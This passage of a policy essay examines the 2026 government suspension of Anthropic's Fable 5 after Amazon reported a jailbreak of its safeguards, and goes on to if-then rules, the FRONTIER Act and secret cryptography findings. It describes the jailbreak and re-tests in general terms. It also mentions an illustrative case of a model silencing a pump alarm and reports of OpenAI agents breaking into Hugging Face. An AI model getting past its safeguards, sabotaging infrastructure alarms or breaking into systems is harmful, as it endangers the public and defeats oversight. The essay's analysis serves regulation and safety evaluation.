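The order's legal basis was weak. Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners of every nationality and did not say what military use it feared. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the authority "novel and uncertain", partly because a person who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model itself. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

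### Sacks's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said on 13 June that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order when Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the government wanted to lift the order as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

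Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, says that the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. According to the statement, the flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

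Despite their tone, both sides say that Amazon got past a safeguard and that Anthropic did not withdraw the model when officials raised the matter. Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence is more about procedure than about what the company knew, because the same statement says it had reviewed the report it believed was behind the order.

Anthropic and the White House disagree about how much warning the company received. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a security threat, while White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation. The two sides also disagree about whether the flaw was serious. Sacks argued that a bypass enabling someone to operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious. He would be right if the bypass did enable that, but Amazon's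 results did not show that it did.

The news site Semafor reported another possible motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials never raised the subject when they discussed the jailbreak. Evidence of hostile use would have supported the order much more strongly than a laboratory test could, so it is odd that Sacks's public defence of the order relied on the jailbreak.

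In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. If CAISI had reproduced the bypass before 12 June, the government had more than a single demonstration. But the government published no result showing this, and Lutnick mentioned none in his letter to Anthropic.

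### Objections from Congress and security experts

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, accepted that some frontier models might warrant export restrictions, but he told CyberScoop that such decisions needed a transparent process with consistent standards (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). He also doubted the administration's motive. It had weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic, which it had labelled a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection with that dispute.

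Four House members from both parties asked better questions than most commentators. In their 18 June *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what "evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied, who had run the tests, whether other public models had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

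Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter on 14 June asking the government to reverse the order. The letter had 126 signatures when SC Media first reported on it and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them away hurt the people who repair software. Defense One (2026) reports that they asked for democratically made rules based on scientific evidence, and for enforcement that gives companies time to fix problems.

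The signatures are better evidence about the harm the order did than about the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who signed the letter, appears to have been the only outsider to read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that her colleagues had not seen it and were sure that "whatever the paper says", the order did too much harm to defence. Many signatories worked for companies that use such models. One critic, Zack Korman, pointed out that most defenders never had access to Mythos anyway.

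Moussouris's own judgement is more useful because she could describe the test. The researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and people had to do several steps by hand to get the final output. She thought the model had done ordinary defensive work and that it was wrong to call the result a bypass. An attacker's hardest task is often finding an unknown flaw in a large body of code, which this test did not measure. Stamos made a similar point in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), saying that Fable 5 could not search the whole Linux kernel for flaws and that Amazon did not claim it could.

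### The same result on other models

Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight, could also write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous October.

Reproducing Amazon's result confirmed that the outputs were real but removed the reason for singling out Fable 5, although replication usually strengthens the case for acting on a result. An attacker could get the same outputs from GPT-5.5, which the order left on sale, so the marginal risk from what Amazon had shown was about zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone with the report and a subscription to a rival's model could easily check its claim by trying the same tasks.

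An administration official told Axios that the other models did not pose the same national security risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. On this view, the danger was what other capabilities the bypass might unlock. The blogger thezvi gives the best version of this argument in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, which is that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, people should worry that it got out, even though it attacked nobody. He thinks the argument fails here because nothing had escaped.

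Anthropic's comparison cannot settle that disagreement because the tasks were too easy. Even a small, older model could pass them, so Fable 5 would have produced the same outputs whether the bypass unlocked all of its abilities or almost none. thezvi suggests a better experiment, using real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Testers would see whether someone using the bypass on Fable 5 did any better than someone using the weaker models.

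Some invented numbers show how much such a test could reveal. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that the bypass unlocks Mythos-level hacking. The easy tasks leave that estimate at 30%, since the model would pass them either way. Suppose also that Fable 5 would solve a hard task 80% of the time if unlocked, but 10% of the time if its safeguards still held. One failure would lower the estimate to about 9%, and three failures on separate tasks would lower it to about 0.5%. CAISI could have run a test like this over a weekend if it had suitable flaws available.

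The re-tests could also support a wider rule. At least eight other models write exploit code on request, so an official who considers this dangerous would, to be consistent, need a rule for all of them. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is a strong objection to a general ban but a weak one to a general duty to test safeguards and report serious jailbreaks. However, no American rule could recall the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people have already downloaded.

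Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by saying that its safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already in use. Using existing models as the baseline risks the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still seem comparable. A regulator who ruled out comparisons with rivals' models, as California's SB 53 does for dangerous information, would have had a reason to act on Amazon's finding, though not against Anthropic alone.

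### Repair and return

Lutnick loosened the order on 26 June. Mythos 5 could return to organisations on an approved list, and Anthropic's foreign employees regained access too. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed suspended, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

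Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it could reasonably come back first because the government could choose who used it. Fable 5 depended on its safeguards to control what the public could do with it. The same reasoning suggests that Commerce need not have taken Mythos 5 away from vetted partners on 12 June.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

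In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes those requests to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because its own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had justified the order.

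Attackers can retry, so a 99% block rate offers less protection than it appears to. But Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and that it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

The repair made the model worse at routine coding because the new classifier flags more harmless requests. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could remove the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. She was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block Amazon's technique, but right that blocking it would weaken the model, and she later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

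Anthropic also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure and, given the manual steps involved, probably on the third. If this scale had existed on 11 June, Amodei and the White House could have argued about four scores instead of the word "serious". However, the first measure is another name for marginal risk and has the same weakness.

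Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing for joint tests. OpenAI was already under similar pressure. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that, on the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners the government had approved. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". The scheme, which Trump had created in June with a promise of no mandatory licence, had therefore become much less voluntary. By the time of that hearing, a Republican and a Democrat in the House had drafted a federal bill to give oversight a firmer legal basis.

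### The advice for 12 June

The case for the order depended on several claims, and the evidence for them was very uneven:

| Claim | Public evidence by 12 June |
|---|---|
| Mythos-class models can carry out serious attacks | Independent tests by UK AISI on weakly defended networks, and the benchmarks that Epoch AI reviewed |
| Someone can get past a Fable 5 safeguard | One report, from Amazon |
| The bypass unlocks the dangerous abilities | None |
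| Withdrawing the model would make attacks harder | None, and Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could do the same tasks |

A supporter of precaution could reasonably have wanted a pause. A tool that helped strangers break into power grids or banks would be a grave threat, and outsiders had already confirmed much of what the underlying model could do. But the missing facts could be measured within days, so good precautionary advice would have been to suspend Fable 5 for perhaps a week, have CAISI test the bypass on hard tasks, and let the suspension lapse unless the tests found something. A lighter measure might have been to send every security-related request to Opus 4.8 during the tests, as Fable 5 already did with the requests it blocked.

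The order went well beyond that advice. It applied "until further notice", covered a second model available only to vetted partners, and set no condition for ending it, although Sacks publicly named one the next day. It also cut off foreign researchers who might have helped find the answer. thezvi notes that these included UK AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and quotes reports that Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one.

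Supporters of the evidence-threshold view would have left Fable 5 on sale and asked for the comparison with other models first. That advice looks good in hindsight, but if the bypass had unlocked Mythos-level hacking, attackers could have used it while the testers worked, and damage from stolen data or a crippled hospital is hard to undo. thezvi thought the government's evidence was absurd but still believed that Anthropic should have taken the model down when the White House asked and argued its case afterwards, mainly because refusing was politically reckless. A voluntary pause of a few days would also have been easier to reverse than a government order.

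### The advice for 30 June

By the end of June, the two views led to nearly the same recommendation. On the evidence-threshold view, the government should have lifted the order well before the 30th, because it had produced no public evidence of added risk in 18 days. Moussouris had described the report by 15 June, and the comparison with GPT-5.5 was available from the first evening.

Regulators following most versions of the precautionary view would also have lifted the order, because the one specific reason for suspecting Fable 5 had gone. Under a version that makes the developer prove safety, they could have kept the model off the market indefinitely by demanding complete resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic says complete resistance is probably impossible for any model, and that someone is likely to find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who demanded that standard would have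 to withdraw every other frontier model too.

Supporters of the two views would still have disagreed about the repair. A precautionary official might welcome the new classifier as an easy safeguard in case the bypass reached further than anyone had shown. Someone who wanted evidence of marginal risk would ask what the extra blocking achieved. Opus 4.8, which now receives the blocked requests, could already find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so the classifier added almost no safety for the tasks in Amazon's report. It also sometimes stops programmers from fixing their own code.

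## Rules that need little evidence or produce it

The suspension of Fable 5 went badly partly because nobody had decided beforehand what evidence would justify or end it. Governments can prepare for the next unreplicated demonstration by adopting rules that impose little burden and produce evidence, and by agreeing in advance how they will respond to particular findings. People can support both measures without agreeing about how dangerous AI is.

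### Ignorance as a reason to act

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues argue for adopting process rules quickly, even while substantive rules are delayed until there is more evidence. They illustrate the difference with food. A ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label is a process rule. Doubts about whether an ingredient is harmful are a reason not to ban it, but they make it more useful to know which foods contain it.

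The same reasoning applies to rules that cover only models trained with at least a certain amount of computing power. Computing power can be a poor guide to danger, so a ban based on it could take harmless models off the market. But a registration requirement would at worst make a few companies fill in unnecessary forms.

The invented figures from the earlier licensing example support this argument. The reporting duty cost $100 million over five years, and it was worth $5 billion to know at the outset whether the alarming finding was real. If the duty had a 2% chance of settling that question immediately, it would pay for itself even if it prevented no harm.

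A rule can be burdensome even if it is called a process rule, however. A duty to test a model before release has the effect of a three-month ban if the tests take three months. Similarly, a court found that the EPA's rule on weighing scientific evidence determined outcomes, though the agency had called it procedural. Legislators should consider how much of a burden a rule imposes and how easily they can end it.

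### Fifteen ways to gather evidence

Casper and colleagues propose fifteen goals for process rules. A government could adopt them without deciding which AI risk is the most serious. In the water town case, where one team got a model to silence a pump alarm, they would help officials answer different questions:

| Purpose | Goals | What officials could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public expertise | A government institute that studies AI risks | Whether the transcript is credible |
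| Knowing what exists | A register of models; basic facts and intended behaviour; computing power used | Which model it was, and which others resemble it |
| Assessing risk | Developers' own assessments; outsiders' assessments | Whether anyone tested for this before release |
| Safeguards | Plans to reduce risk; security measures; shutdown procedures | Whether the developer can cut the model off |
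| Watching for harm | Monitoring after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content | Whether it has happened at a real waterworks |
| Accountability | Access to the documents; comparison with competitors' documents in court; whistleblower protection | Whether the developer knew, and did less than its rivals |

Most of the goals only require developers to document something, which makes them easy to meet but limits what they achieve. The shutdown goal, for example, requires a developer to document whether it has a shutdown procedure, but not to have one. Casper and colleagues still expect the documents to change behaviour, because a company that knows a court may read its records has a reason to take more care.

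They also scored seven jurisdictions against the fifteen goals in February 2025. The European Union fully met nine and the United States only one, by having a government institute, which they feared the new administration would close. It survived under a new name, CAISI. Several other entries have changed, or might have been expected to:

| Entry | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US, developers' own risk assessments | No | Partly, under California's law |
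| US, outsiders' risk assessments | No | Still no, though Illinois will require compliance audits from 2028 |
| US, whistleblower protection | No | Partly, under California's law |
| US, incident reporting | No | Partly, in California now and in New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| EU, outsiders' risk assessments | Partly | Still partly, under a voluntary code with exemptions |
| UK, incident reporting | No | Still no |

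All the American progress in the table came from states.

### The parts of an if-then rule

Even with evidence of a risk, someone must still decide how to respond. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed that developers, and eventually governments, make that decision in advance. For example, if a model could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users could not easily get that help, and would delay the model until that protection was ready.

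The seventeen researchers who asked for strong evidence in 2024 endorsed if-then rules in 2025. They noted that governments already use such rules in fiscal, climate and disaster policy, and that people who disagree about when evidence will appear can still work together on the response. A sceptic who thinks a model will never help a novice build a weapon can accept Karnofsky's rule because they would expect it never to take effect.

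A rule for the water town would need five parts:

1. **Trigger.** The model silences the alarm in more than 1% of attempts.
2. **Test.** An outside team makes 500 attempts with the original prompt and tools. If 15 succeed, the true rate is probably between 2% and 5%, which is clearly above the trigger. The original 200 attempts could not rule out a rate of about 1%.
3. **Responder.** The law names one official who must act on the result.
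4. **Response.** The official orders the developer to block the model from pump-control software.
5. **Expiry.** The order lapses after 45 days unless a second team gets a similar result.

A rule that lacks one of these parts tends to fail predictably. Without a defined test, people argue about whether the trigger has been met. Without a responder, people can agree that it has been met but wait for someone else to act. Without an expiry date, a false alarm can leave a restriction in place for years, as happened with Kenya's ban on genetically modified crops.

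The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains several rules that need little evidence or produce it. This voluntary document explains how developers can meet the EU AI Act's duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington research institute CSIS, developers set their own risk tiers and explain which they consider acceptable. They therefore decide what level of risk triggers their own safeguards.

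The code also requires an outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Both exemptions are risky, because a developer could use the first to compare each new model with the last while the total danger grew, and the second gives developers little reason to help more evaluators get started. Yoshua Bengio, who helped to write the code, said that companies should not "grade their own homework", while companies complained that the requirement went beyond the Act even with these exemptions.

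The code sets stricter deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The EU, like New York, will therefore receive some reports before they are confirmed. Accepting unconfirmed reports is sensible when regulators do nothing more than read them.

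### Whether one result should fire a trigger

One sound demonstration is enough to trigger a rule based on what a model can do, but not one based on how often the model does it. Drafters therefore decide how much replication a rule needs when they choose between the two triggers.

Regulators have to decide how many false alarms they can tolerate. Suppose a developer runs 50 trigger tests a year on models that are safe, and each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If a second, independent test has to confirm every alarm, the chance drops to about 2%. But if each test detects a real danger 80% of the time, requiring both to detect it lowers the detection rate to 64%.

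A two-stage rule eases this trade-off. The first result would trigger quick, limited measures, such as closer monitoring and an immediate repeat of the test, and only a second such result would trigger a suspension. If the harm could spread widely within days, the first result might also justify a short suspension.

Anthropic has gone further and treated a threshold as met before observing the speed-up it describes. The threshold, in the company's safety policy, covers AI that speeds up AI research and applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

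A trigger based on expectations gives people time to prepare, which helps if safeguards take months to build. But nobody can replicate a forecast, so outsiders have to check the reasons for it. Five days earlier, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This supports the forecast, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

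We also can't tell from the company's interests whether the forecast is right, because declaring the threshold met invites stricter scrutiny but also signals to prospective investors that the technology is advancing quickly. Expectations are a reasonable trigger for a company's own precautions, but they would be a poor one for a government ban because officials could impose it whenever they were worried enough.

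### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal law built mainly on process rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte's office invited comments before the two representatives introduced a formal bill. The 269-page draft also covered jobs, research and cybersecurity.

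DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the act's two main sections on AI safety. Section 111 would require large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. All frontier developers would have to publish reports on their models and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents. Section 112 would require large developers to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI. These auditors would check that a developer obeyed the law. They would also judge whether its efforts to reduce risk were adequate, which the audits in Illinois do not do.

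Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that Claude Mythos Preview had demonstrated "in an instant" that AI brings enormous risk. She wanted reporting and audits first, rather than congressional restrictions on such models, because legislators could take up many other policies once they had "visibility into these models". This is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend.

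Trahan reasoned the same way about jobs. Her article *Congress must act now on AI* warned against waiting for a crisis, and her office quoted its line that laid-off factory workers "didn't need a study to tell them what was coming". Yet she told Hendrix that Congress needed accurate data before it reformed taxes or the safety net. The draft would have employers report when AI had contributed to a mass layoff. These positions are consistent if only the expensive changes must wait for evidence.

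Most critics objected to the draft's three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Before the draft appeared, a coalition of advocacy groups had urged Trahan, in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026), to reject any such deal. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports opposition in her own state. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

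Bullock called the proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written. Courts would probably apply its ban on state laws broadly, and the ban would stop states from passing stronger laws from 2027 through 2029. This is a serious flaw in a law meant to produce evidence, because if the reports revealed a new danger in the first year, states could not respond by regulating how companies develop models.

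Bullock also found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

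### Emergency orders with an expiry date

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety sections into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which addresses several of these complaints. The only state rules it would block are new duties on frontier developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had criticised the draft, endorsed the bill after the sponsors made changes.

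The bill also adds an if-then rule. If an auditor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on that power, which make a useful comparison with the suspension of Fable 5:

| Part | Order against Fable 5 | Order under the FRONTIER Act |
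|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None stated in the letter | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
| Test | None published | The Secretary's published methods, if there are any |
| Responder | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Response | A licence requirement for all foreign users, which took two models offline | Suspension or restriction of all or part of a model's development or use |
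| Expiry | "Until further notice" | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable only on a fresh finding |

The Secretary would have to state what would end the order and, if the developer asked for a hearing, justify the order there. No federal official could use another law, such as export controls, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. These rules would have helped Anthropic in June, though a provisional order could still last more than twice as long as the 18-day suspension of Fable 5.

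The trigger for issuing an order is the weakest part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Act largely copies the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which sets no probability, and it does not require anyone to reproduce the finding. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and a final order needs a written explanation but no second test. The Secretary must consult the official in charge of AI security but may overrule that person. A cautious Secretary and an alarmed one could therefore treat the same demonstration quite differently.

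Congress has not passed the bill, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In September, Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

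### A secret finding about encryption

In December 2026 governments and companies acted on findings that the public could not check. On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

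Governments and companies were already moving to newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the response was to speed up that move. The two companies said their findings did not affect the newer standards. Both brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

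A network owner needs little public proof to act on this because switching to the new standards would be worthwhile even if the findings were wrong. Suppose a bank already plans to spend $100 million on the switch in three years. If money earns 5% a year, spending it now costs the bank about $14 million extra in today's terms. A ban on something the bank would otherwise have kept would cost the whole $100 million. If both measures prevented the same harm, the early switch would be worth making even if that harm were only about a seventh as likely as it would need to be to justify the ban. Rushing can also cause faults and outages, which would reduce the early switch's advantage but not eliminate it.

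The finding was also easier to confirm than most of the demonstrations that have alarmed legislators. An expert can usually check a mathematical weakness by working through the argument, whereas one transcript can't establish that a model tends to blackmail people. The British agency's confirmation is therefore worth a good deal, even though the agency relied on an American briefing and published nothing that outsiders could use to repeat the check.

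A ban needs more public proof than the early switch, partly because a ban harms the company that sells the product and the customers who use it. The company should be able to see and challenge the government's evidence, and its customers deserve an explanation. The early switch involves no penalty, and the two companies that announced it had seen their own evidence. Publishing the methods could also have helped attackers before network owners finished switching.

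Secrecy still has drawbacks. A hospital that can't replace all its systems at once doesn't know which to replace first. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but Bitcoin's price fell sharply anyway, according to Bloomingbit (2026).

The same secret evidence would not justify a ban on using AI for cryptography research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause such work, though the companies' statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing it because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. To answer Goldwasser, the government would need evidence of how close other researchers are to making the same discoveries, which the weaknesses don't provide.

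### Paperwork and stricter rules later

Process rules do cost money to follow. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would report on the largest developers at least every six months, and each developer would have to respond within 14 days. But these rules apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development and earned over $5 billion in revenue in the past three years. If compliance cost such a company $20 million a year, it would add up to at most 0.6% of the company's average yearly spending on AI development. Casper and colleagues add that the leading developers have already publicly committed to some of the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments.

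The burden could be heavier for a company with $60 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion of its investors' money. It would have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit, though it would not need a licensed auditor to judge its safeguards.

Opponents also worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Trahan gave that worry some support by calling the draft's policies "a foundation for future regulation". A month after she and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted to add requirements on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The public had just learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Legislators who tighten a rule because of a real break-in are using evidence as the evidence-threshold view recommends.

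Rules also become weaker. CSIS notes that in July 2025 California legislators amended SB 53 to require companies to hire outside evaluators, then removed the requirement before the final vote. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them, so they could reduce the number of companies covered without a vote in Congress but not increase it. The drawback is that a dangerous model trained more efficiently might fall below the threshold.

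### False reassurance and missing replications

Casper and colleagues answer the objections about paperwork and stricter rules, but they say less about the danger that process rules will reassure people without making them safer. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its safety practices. A legislator who counted published frameworks would rate xAI as highly as its competitors.

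Audits can mislead in the same way. Developers pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors in a lightly supervised market to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by requiring a licence, which an auditor can lose if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But the bill also shields auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victims can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This may persuade more firms to become auditors, but it removes a reason for them to be careful.

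An auditor's favourable report is itself a single result if nobody has repeated the tests behind it. The bill requires each report to describe its methods, which would help another team repeat them, but companies may redact the public version to protect trade secrets and security.

None of the fifteen goals requires replication. An outside assessment comes closest, but the assessor may run different tests and never repeat the one that caused alarm. The FRONTIER Act would allow, but not require, the government to order a new assessment of the largest developers to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is the bill's most useful provision for dealing with unreplicated demonstrations.

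As the licensing example showed, waiting without a deadline makes sense only if a replication is likely, which nobody can promise legislators today. Congress could change this by requiring a replication attempt whenever a finding leads to an emergency order, and by requiring the result before the order can be renewed.
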